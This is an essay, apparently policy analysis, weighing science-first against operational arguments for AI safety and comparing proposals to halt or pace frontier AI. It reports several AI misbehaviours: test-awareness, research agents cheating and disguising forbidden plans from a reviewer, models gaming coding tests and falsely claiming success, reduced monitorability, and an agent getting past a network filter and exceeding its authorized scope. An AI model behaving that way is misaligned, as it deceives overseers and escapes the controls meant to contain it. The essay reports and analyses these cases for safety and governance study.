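AI developers can conduct large numbers of trials more easily than a nuclear command can. They could run 30,000 copies of a model for a year, or give one model 30,000 short tasks in an afternoon. But the formula assumes that each trial is independent and that the tests resemble real use.

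Copies of one model aren't independent. If they share a flaw that appears only under a rare condition, observing 30,000 copies that never meet the condition teaches us no more about the flaw than observing one.

The second assumption is a bigger problem. Suppose a model fails less than once in 10,000 times in every situation that testers can safely create. Suppose also that one in 100 situations in real use is of a kind they couldn't create, such as a real chance to take control of a company's money, and that the model fails in one in ten of those. Its overall failure rate is then at least 0.01 × 0.1, or one in 1,000, which is ten times the limit. No number of further tests in the safe conditions would reveal this.

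A capable model may also be able to tell that it is being tested. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI doing research that names a test file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test to the model being tested. A person would probably avoid that mistake, but models can also recognize where a text came from using clues that people would never think to check.

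Theory can get around these limits, as it did for Compton's colleagues, who didn't need a million test explosions. This is the best argument for putting the science first. Perrow would reply that a calculation covers only the hazards someone thought to include, and Downer would add that it may contain a false assumption. Both are right, but a well-tested theory can still justify far more confidence than having no theory.

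### An example with two sources of failure

A simple model shows when better science matters more than better operation. Let s be the chance that the method for making an AI system safe is wrong, and o the chance of an operational failure, such as ignoring an alarm. Suppose that either is enough to cause a catastrophe and that they are independent. The total risk is

1 − (1 − s)(1 − o).

If s is 0.20 and o is 0.05, the total is 1 − 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.24. The table compares this with the reverse case.

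| | s = 0.20, o = 0.05 | s = 0.05, o = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| **Total risk** | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| **With perfect operation (o = 0)** | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| **With a method certain to be right (s = 0)** | 0.05 | 0.20 |

The total is the same in both cases, but the best remedy is different. In the first column, a perfectly run company still faces a 20 percent risk, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect. In the second, most of the danger is operational, so Perrow's argument fits better. Nobody has measured s or o for frontier AI, so these numbers only illustrate the disagreement.

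A method is either right or wrong, so the risk that it is wrong (s) applies once, whereas the risk of operational failure (o) recurs every year. If o is 5 percent a year, the chance of at least one operational failure in 20 years is about 64 percent (1 − 0.95^20). If s is still 20 percent, perfecting the method would leave a 64 percent risk, while perfecting the operation would leave 20 percent. The science-first argument could therefore be right about the first superintelligence and Perrow right about the decades after it.

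The assumption of independence is also doubtful. A competitive race could make developers both accept an untested method and ignore alarms. Suppose the chance of a race is even, and that s is 0.35 and o is 0.09 with a race, but 0.05 and 0.01 without one. Their averages match the table's first column, and the average risk barely changes, from 24 percent to about 23. But the risk is 41 percent with a race and 6 percent without one, so preventing the race would reduce risk more than perfecting operations would.

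Good operators can also make up for bad science if they notice in time that a method isn't working. Suppose they catch a wrong method half the time and stop safely. With s = 0.20 and o = 0.05, the risk is

0.20 × 0.5 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.14,

instead of 0.24. This is the strongest reply to the claim that careful operation can't help before the science is done. It depends on the failure giving some warning, and on people understanding the system well enough to recognize it.

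### Whether the science is advancing

The science-first argument would be much weaker if researchers were quickly learning how to make AI safe. The most encouraging evidence from 2026 comes from Anthropic, where Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI systems do safety research (*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, 2026).

They picked ten known faults, including deception, flattery, and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed and tried ways of retraining a small model, and shared the results. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on a single chip, and a run lasted up to 48 hours. The agents could not copy the behaviour of a better model.

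Chen and colleagues scored each attempt by how much of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect score. A model that rises from 40 to 70 out of 100 closes half the gap. They then combined three to five tests so that the whole score was zero if the model failed to improve on even one, which kept an agent from succeeding by overfitting to a single test.

The best methods reduced all ten faults without a large loss of ability. They also helped on a test the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic reports that, for deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and human researchers closed 20 percent. The comparison favours the agents, because the 28 researchers each had up to eight hours to propose an idea and could not revise it after seeing a result. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it includes some luck.

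In a smaller trial, Claude Sonnet 5 retrained an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the retrained model scored 65 percent on a simulated audit of the ten faults. The released Opus 4.8, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 percent. A weaker model can apparently retrain a somewhat stronger one usefully, at least for faults people already know how to measure.

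Chen and colleagues acknowledge that agents can't improve a score that doesn't exist, so the method doesn't reach faults that are unknown or very rare. Tests of behaviour over days of independent work would be much slower, so alignment might fall behind capability. The monitors also caught 39 cases of cheating among 1,601 attempts. In most of them an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to get a forbidden plan past the reviewer by disguising it.

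This is progress in engineering, and it weakens any claim that alignment methods never carry over to new conditions. I don't think it answers Byrnes's argument. The agents succeeded through hundreds of cheap, harmless trials, and he agrees that trial and error works when such trials are available. The agents also didn't produce a theory of why the winning methods work.

People built steam engines for more than a century before thermodynamics explained them, so perhaps no theory is needed. But boilers exploded while people were learning, and each explosion killed a limited number of people.

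Other reports from 2026 are less encouraging. After security incidents involving its models, Anthropic found that its audits before release had not warned it of misalignment this severe. One fault, which it calls biased reasoning, had become less common in successive models. Anthropic suspects that changes in training caused the decline, but it couldn't identify a single root cause of the problem. The improvement is welcome, but Anthropic can only partly explain it, so it's a poor basis for predicting how the next model will behave.

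OpenAI has reported reduced monitorability in GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it began releasing in September 2026. Monitorability is how well an overseer can tell what a model is doing, usually from its written reasoning. A decline is a problem under both arguments, because researchers lose a way of studying the model and operators lose some of the warning time that might have prevented the July attack.

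Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, joined the board of its nonprofit foundation in September 2026. He said the industry is not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level (Raj 2026, *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*), citing "the continued difficulty of alignment" and the speed at which AI may soon take over AI research. He also predicted that people would permanently lose control of a superintelligence built "without more robust alignment" (Mint, *After Anthropic's Jacob Coxon, OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns*). He knows the field well and has no obvious reason to exaggerate the shortcomings of a company whose board he was joining, though his word doesn't settle the matter.

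### Letting AI do the missing research

If AI speeds up research in general, it might also supply the missing science. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, describe the usual plan, in which researchers confirm that one generation of AI isn't secretly working against them, use it to help assess the next generation, and repeat. They argue that this could go badly wrong even if no AI tries to sabotage the work.

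Much alignment research consists of tasks without clear criteria, on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Deciding how far an honesty test predicts honesty in the real world, for example, lacks the clear standard of success that proving a theorem has. If developers train an AI on human approval of such judgements, it learns to produce work people approve of, and the remaining mistakes are the ones reviewers tend to miss. Current models already misreport difficult work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29 percent of samples.

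Bowkis and colleagues worry just as much about how people combine good studies. They imagine ten papers that each suggest a new model is safe. If all ten rely on the same false assumption, they can all be wrong, just as a shared weakness can defeat several layers of safeguards. AI researchers built from one model would have many assumptions in common, and they could write far more papers than anyone could check for shared assumptions.

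The errors can also accumulate over generations. If each assessment has a 95 percent chance of being right, and every one relies on the last, the chance that ten in a row are right is about 60 percent.

Automated research could still succeed. Human scientists share assumptions too, and Bowkis and colleagues propose ways to measure and reduce the problem, such as testing automated researchers on finished projects whose results they haven't seen. But a growing number of favourable results is weaker evidence than it seems, and the plan needs advances in the kind of judgement that is hardest to check.

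### Safety cases

In September 2026 OpenAI called for safety cases, which operators in several hazardous industries already have to write. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer has to state what could go wrong, explain why it won't, and give evidence for each step. This puts the burden of proof on the people who expect nothing to go wrong, as Scott Sagan wanted for nuclear weapons.

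A regulator could apply the science-first argument by requiring safety cases. If a developer can't write a convincing case for superintelligence, the science is missing and the developer has to wait. A case for a chatbot or a narrow research tool might be fairly easy to write, because these systems have limited stated uses and people can check their output.

A safety case can't be better than the knowledge behind it. Bowkis and colleagues fear safety cases that persuade reviewers but are badly wrong, particularly when AI systems write most of the evidence. A developer under pressure might also treat the safety case as paperwork. Asking outsiders to look for flaws in the case, and requiring the developer to state in it which assumptions the pieces of evidence share, would help with both problems.

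Perrow's objection would remain even if the safety case were honest and competent. A safety case can only address failures that someone has imagined, and the accidents he describes come from combinations that nobody imagined. A regulator could partly address his objection by requiring the case to cover who would notice if the safety method itself failed, how long they would have to respond, and whether they could still stop the system. A developer can answer those questions for today's models with drills and measurements, but the answers for superintelligence depend on science that doesn't exist yet.

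## Which calls to halt AI rest on which argument

A regulator that required safety cases would in effect halt any project whose developer couldn't write a convincing one. Several groups want governments to halt AI more directly, but they disagree about what should stop, whom the rule should bind and what would end the halt. The last of these best distinguishes their arguments, because people who think the science is missing have a reason to resume development once researchers find it, while people who think accidents are built into the technology do not.

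### Proposals for a ban

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published the Statement on Superintelligence, which more than 70,000 people have signed. The signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it. They don't say which governments should impose the ban.

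The statement's condition of scientific consensus is the science-first argument in its plainest form. Its condition of public buy-in is about consent, which brings it closer to Perrow, who wanted the public's fears to count alongside the experts' calculations. The Future of Life Institute's reasons also include economic displacement and loss of civil liberties, which even a perfectly safe superintelligence could cause. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports that in the organizers' own poll, 64 percent agreed with the statement and 5 percent preferred the status quo.

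*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is closer to a draft treaty. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. People would keep today's safe applications. The halt would last until AI development could proceed without catastrophic risks, including misaligned AI, geopolitical instability and deliberate misuse. It might therefore have to continue even after alignment is solved, since an obedient superintelligence could still help its owner start a war.

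*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban superintelligence with no end date or condition for ending the ban. It would also pause other advanced AI until a new cabinet-level agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, similar to the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban.

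The proposed ban defines superintelligence broadly, as any system that matches or exceeds human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor could argue that some existing models already qualify, and the new agency would supervise the destruction of superintelligence. A ban meant for a future technology might then reach products that millions of people use.

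Stop AI, a civil resistance group, wants governments to ban smarter-than-human AI permanently. Its reasons include human extinction, mass unemployment, and a belief about the place human thought should have in the world. If AI takes most jobs because it works well, that is not an accident in Perrow's sense, and no safety research would prevent it. So part of the group's case for a permanent ban rests on neither of the two arguments.

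### Proposals to slow down

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 want mechanisms for a slowdown to be prepared first because, according to the signatories quoted in Fortune (2026), the world "lacks" such mechanisms. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counts 1,224 signatures and explains that the letter doesn't ask for a change of pace now. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* also notes that the signatories don't call for a pause.

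The signatories' worry is close to Perrow's idea of tight coupling. If AI systems do more of the research that produces their successors, people have less time to notice and correct a mistake. Perrow thought designers had to build slack into tightly coupled systems beforehand, and the signatories similarly want the brake ready before anyone needs it. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines "pacing" more exactly as controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified level of capability.

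Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, took up the idea in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He said he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up AI research and because the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, as badly misaligned as that one, could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. Under his three-step plan, companies would give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, developers in democratic countries would coordinate, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training".

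Amodei's case for slowing down is partly science-first. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He considers today's models worth studying, and believes an extra year or two of alignment research before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. But this supports a halt about as well as it supports a slowdown, since the agreement Scher and colleagues drafted would still let researchers study existing models. To justify a slowdown over a halt, Amodei would need to show that researchers also need a steady supply of more capable models.

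*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 30, 2026) proposes legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and rules for pacing the frontier. The most unusual part is the speed limit, which Amodei compares to a control rod in a reactor, according to a hostile commentary, *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026). Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors, and a government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself that exempts safety work.

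A fixed wait matters more as development gets faster. Suppose building a model takes b days, the wait is w days, and each model helps build the next. Each generation then takes b + w days.

| Days to build each model | No wait | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 2 links a year | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 30 | 12 | 8.3 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 365 | 24 | 4.0 |

At today's pace the 14-day wait changes little. If automated research cut the building time to a day, the wait would slow the chain about fifteenfold, and a 90-day wait would hold it to four links a year. The rule therefore limits runaway speed, but not the size of each improvement. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI makes the related complaint that nothing Amodei proposes would stop progress from accelerating dramatically from where it is now.

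In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz describes Amodei's position as a theory of "operational excellence". Amodei does write that with the right choices people can make the risks of AI very small. Perrow denies this on structural grounds for complex, tightly coupled systems, and Yudkowsky and Soares deny it for any system that nobody understands. Amodei also promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible, but Mowshowitz can't find an explanation of how the company would discover this.

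That promise reverses the burden of proof in the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories would ban superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe, whereas Amodei would continue until his company believed that it couldn't be made safe. Most expert opinion now lies between those two judgments, so whether development continues depends largely on which default is chosen.

### Which proposals amount to abandonment

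| Proposal | What stops | Who is bound | What ends the stop | Main argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Statement on Superintelligence** | Superintelligence | Unspecified | Scientific consensus and public support | Missing science, and consent |
| **Scher and colleagues** | Large-scale training and dangerous research | States in a US–China coalition | Development without catastrophic risk | Missing science, misuse and conflict |
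| **Sanders and Casar, ban** | Superintelligence | People and companies under US law | Nothing | Loss of control |
| **Sanders and Casar, pause** | Other advanced AI | People and companies under US law | A working regulator with rules | Weak oversight |
| **Stop AI** | Smarter-than-human AI | Anyone under a government that agrees | Nothing | Extinction, jobs and the place of human thought |
| ***Pacing the Frontier*** | Nothing yet | Nobody yet | Does not apply | Too little time, and no brake |
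| **Amodei** | Use of new models to build successors, for 60 to 90 days | Frontier developers | The wait runs out, unless an agency extends it | Careful operation, with time for research |

Only Stop AI's demand and the permanent part of the Sanders–Casar bill amount to abandonment in Perrow's sense, and neither rests on his theory of accidents. The bill's temporary pause is closer to his political argument, because it would end once an independent regulator was doing its job.

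Conditional and permanent halts differ less in practice. A halt whose condition has a 5 percent chance of being met each year lasts 20 years on average. At 0.5 percent, it lasts 200 years, which is effectively permanent for anyone alive today. "Broad scientific consensus" could easily be that hard to reach, given how widely the researchers in the AI Impacts survey disagreed about the danger. A permanent ban could also turn out to be temporary, since a later Congress could quickly repeal it.

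Supporters of a conditional halt could make it more credible by saying what evidence would end it. For example, they could require researchers to correctly predict how new models behave in unfamiliar situations, which would give both sides a goal to work towards. Without a stated requirement, a developer may suspect that supporters will tighten the condition each time researchers come close to meeting it.

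### Three precedents

Biologists have successfully carried out one conditional halt. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or adding genes from tumour viruses. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under safeguards matched to its estimated risk, but that some experiments should remain off limits. One safeguard was to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory.

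The US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into guidelines in 1976. It relaxed them over the following years, as the feared harms did not occur, and in 1982 American regulators approved human insulin made by bacteria. Soon afterwards, Perrow placed recombinant DNA among the technologies he thought should be restricted.

This pause is the best precedent for a science-first halt, but the conditions were unusually good. It lasted seven months, covered a few kinds of experiment, and affected a fairly small field in which one government funder had a lot of influence. Researchers could also study the hazards with small, contained experiments. Byrnes and his critics disagreed about whether AI researchers can do the same. Researchers can study deception in a small model safely enough, but they can't be sure that a superintelligence would behave the same way.

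Nuclear weapons, Perrow's leading candidate for abandonment, are a much less encouraging case. In 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect in January 2021. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined. They have about 12,000 warheads, compared with some 70,000 in the mid-1980s. Much of that reduction came from decisions and agreements by Washington and Moscow, which owned nearly all the weapons and whose treaties included inspections. South Africa gave up its whole arsenal, but it had only six bombs. A ban signed mainly by countries that don't have a technology does little to remove it from those that do, which is a reason for Scher and colleagues to put the United States and China at the centre of their agreement.

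Mirror bacteria don't exist yet, and the 38 scientists who warned about them in *Science* in December 2024 thought making one would take at least a decade. They urged researchers not to try and funders not to pay for it unless compelling evidence emerged that mirror life would be safe. So this too was a conditional halt, with the burden of proof on anyone who wants to build, though people often describe it as a call never to build mirror bacteria. The scientists also wanted useful work on individual mirror molecules to continue.

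### Giving up something that does not exist

The mirror bacteria case suggests it's easier to give up a technology before it exists. Nobody earns a living from mirror bacteria, no army relies on them, and a government that banned them would have nothing to confiscate. Germany, by contrast, paid heavily to close working reactors.

Perrow could examine nuclear accidents one by one, but there are no accidents with superintelligence to examine. Anyone who wants to abandon it therefore has to argue from theory and from weaker systems. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, people can easily change a technology's course but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits have grown up around it and change is difficult.

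Superintelligence shares only some of the features that make mirror bacteria easier to ban. It doesn't exist yet, but companies are already trying to build it, and shares in one of them, Anthropic, began trading on the Nasdaq in November 2026. There is also no obvious threshold at which to ban it. A mirror bacterium is either alive or not, whereas developers approach superintelligence through a series of products, each slightly more capable than the last and useful in its own right. A ban has to draw a line somewhere in that series, and developers have an incentive to stop just short of it. The ban would need a safety margin wide enough to cover errors in measuring capability, which would mean giving up some useful systems as well.

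### What developers did in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is reasonable if pausing alone just lets a less careful developer take the lead. But it makes a company's safety policy depend on its rivals' progress, which Barkett and colleagues treat as a sign of drift.

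The summer's incidents led to several pauses anyway. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training of its latest models and a longer hold, until August 28, on its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity tests and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September an OpenAI agent got past a network filter during training. OpenAI paused training of its latest models and would resume only when it was confident of additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal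 tests, according to the Reuters article *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

In November Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. It moved the start from that month to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported the delay on the day of Amodei's second essay. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if progress was too slow. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* adds that the company had so far found more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems.

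These were real sacrifices. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But each company decided for itself when to stop and resume, and the stops covered only part of its work. According to *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a Bulgarian news report, both companies kept releasing frontier models after September, and Anthropic released two in November. Google released four between mid-October and November 18.

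The pauses fit the "restrict" class, or even "tolerate and improve". Most followed an accident or a failed test, and the companies used the time mainly to repair safeguards. The November delay is the best evidence that a developer will slow down before something goes wrong. It also suggests that a developer acting alone will give up to about half of a three-month lead.

Governments can also stop a release. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with US export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Officials acted under existing powers, so a lack of political support is a bigger obstacle to a longer halt than a lack of authority.

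### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China are talking about AI, but not about stopping it. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two presidents agreed in September 2026 on a way to warn each other of dangerous incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the dialogue had begun. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

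Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control. Trump told other leaders there that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle the technology (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough, and Washington had further restricted China's access to AI technology days before the meeting.

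The warning channel is a modest but sensible measure. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling the other side. In Perrow's terms, the channel adds slack, because a government that quickly learns an attack came from a stray agent has time to avoid retaliating. It doesn't limit what anyone builds. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 but didn't agree to limit missile numbers until 1972.

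### If rivals continue

The most common objection to halting is that rivals would carry on. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares developers to players in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had raced.

A made-up example shows when the comparison holds. Suppose a developer values surviving in the lead at 10, surviving level with its rival at 8, surviving behind at 4, and a catastrophe at 0. Let the chance of catastrophe be 5 percent if both slow down, 15 percent if one races and 20 percent if both race. The developer's expected results are then:

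| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer slows** | 0.95 × 8 = 7.6 | 0.85 × 4 = 3.4 |
| **Developer races** | 0.85 × 10 = 8.5 | 0.80 × 8 = 6.4 |

Racing is better in both columns, so both race and end up with 6.4 instead of 7.6. A promise to slow down won't last without penalties, because each side gains by breaking it.

Now suppose AI is more dangerous, with a 30 percent chance of catastrophe if one developer races and 40 percent if both do. Racing against a rival that slows yields 0.70 × 10 = 7.0, less than the 7.6 from slowing too. If the rival races, racing is still better (4.8 compared with 2.8). Each developer therefore has reason to slow down if it has good evidence that the other has done so, and penalties for cheating are no longer needed.

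So the objection is weaker the more dangerous both sides believe AI to be. That belief isn't widespread among those who would have to agree. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports that Trump, in Shenzhen, called AI almost entirely positive. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* recounts that Trump had earlier answered Amodei's call to slow down with "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* had described the call as an attempt to hold China back.

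Amodei answers the objection by proposing to slow down only as far as America's lead allows, and to protect that lead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists his measures, which include restricting chip exports to China and preventing the theft of models. These could gain some months, but they also give Beijing a reason to see any slowdown as a trap. Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build AI first. Mowshowitz asks him to say whether he would support a pause that bound every relevant party. This is a good question because the fear of rivals is an argument only against stopping alone.

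### If verification fails

A joint halt depends on knowing whether others comply, and Scher and colleagues make verification central to their agreement because its parties wouldn't trust each other. Large-scale training is fairly easy to look for, since it takes many specialized chips and a lot of electricity. Research is much harder to observe, because a few people can work on a better training method with ordinary computers.

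Detection also takes time. If inspectors have a 30 percent chance each year of finding a secret project, they have about a 76 percent chance of finding a four-year project before it finishes (1 − 0.7⁴). If research produces methods that cut the work to one year, the chance falls to 30 percent. The draft agreement therefore has to restrict research as well as chips, even though research restrictions are more intrusive and harder to check.

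Anthropic has let six METR researchers work inside the company since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico. Mowshowitz thinks the labs have still given evaluators less access than they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. If companies find it hard to give access to evaluators they invited, a suspicious government will find it harder to admit a rival's inspectors.

A halt can be worthwhile without perfect verification. Inspectors don't have to find every small violation if the dangerous projects are large, and even an undetected project would go more slowly if its staff had to hide it. Arms control worked with inspections that could miss a few warheads, because a few warheads made little difference to the military balance. The comparison fails if a single hidden project could produce a superintelligence, so how much inspectors can safely miss depends on how close developers were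 to building one when the halt began.

### If enforcement concentrates power

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, calls the regulator the single point of failure in Amodei's plan. According to Freedom Bunker, he complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never discusses aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also expects large developers to write rules that only they can afford to follow.

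Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project share some of that worry, but their objection leads towards a simpler and stricter rule, while Le Pogam's leads towards less regulation. Common Dreams reports that they expect regulators who judge models one by one to fail, because nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model may become. In their view, companies could then continue their dangerous work with official approval.

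Supporters of a halt can reply that a few companies already hold a great deal of power, and that whoever controlled a superintelligence would hold far more. This is persuasive as long as the halt also binds governments. A ban that stopped private developers but not military laboratories would create the concentration of power it was meant to prevent.

### If computing power piles up

A halt might also make resuming development more dangerous. Factories could keep making chips while nobody was allowed to use them for large training runs. If the computing power available for one run doubled every year, a developer could use 32 times as much after a five-year halt. Models might then improve in one jump instead of five smaller steps, with less chance to learn from mistakes. People in the field call this stored-up capacity an overhang.

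Regulators can reduce the danger by releasing the computing capacity gradually. If they let the limit on training double every six months, developers would need two and a half years to reach 32 times the starting limit. Governments could also restrict chip production during the halt, and manufacturers would probably build fewer chips if their largest customers couldn't use them.

How a halt ends matters more than how much hardware accumulates during it. If it ends because researchers have learned how to build safe systems, a sudden jump in AI capabilities is much less frightening. If it collapses because a government withdraws, everyone may rush to use the stored chips before their rivals do, knowing little more about safety than when they stopped. This gives supporters of a short halt a reason to fund alignment research heavily from the first day. Amodei's slowdown avoids most of this risk,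 but only because developers keep using more computing power during it.

### Perrow's doubts about the enforcers

Perrow doubted that organizations could run dangerous systems safely, and a halt would also need organizations to run it. But his structural argument mostly doesn't apply to those organizations. Inspecting data centres is more like running a post office than a reactor, because one missed inspection doesn't set off others and the inspectors can return next month. Inspectors would also have a simpler job than regulators who license advanced AI. They would only have to find out whether someone was doing prohibited work, while the regulators would have to judge whether a system nobody understands is safe.

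An international halt could become tightly coupled in a crisis, though. If one nuclear-armed state believed that another was weeks from secretly building a superintelligence, it might threaten to attack the data centre, and that belief could be wrong. The false alarms at NORAD show how such a mistake might begin. A warning channel and a rule giving the accused state time to admit inspectors would help.

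Perrow's political argument applies in full. The American and Japanese nuclear regulators gave way to the industries and politicians they were supposed to resist, and AI companies have more money than Tepco did. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI points out that the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted, despite Amodei's essays, would have overridden some state AI laws and limited the government's power to block dangerous models (quoted in Common Dreams). Sanders and Casar would at least give enforcement to a new agency instead of one that promotes AI, the separation Perrow recommended after Fukushima.

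Even a well-designed agency has to enforce a halt for a long time. If a halt has a 3 percent chance of failing in any year, it has about a 46 percent chance of failing within 20 years (1 − 0.97²⁰). A permanent ban faces that yearly risk for as long as anyone wants the technology, whereas a conditional halt faces it only until researchers meet the condition. Perrow's doubts about organizations are therefore a reason to prefer a conditional halt, provided that researchers can meet the condition.
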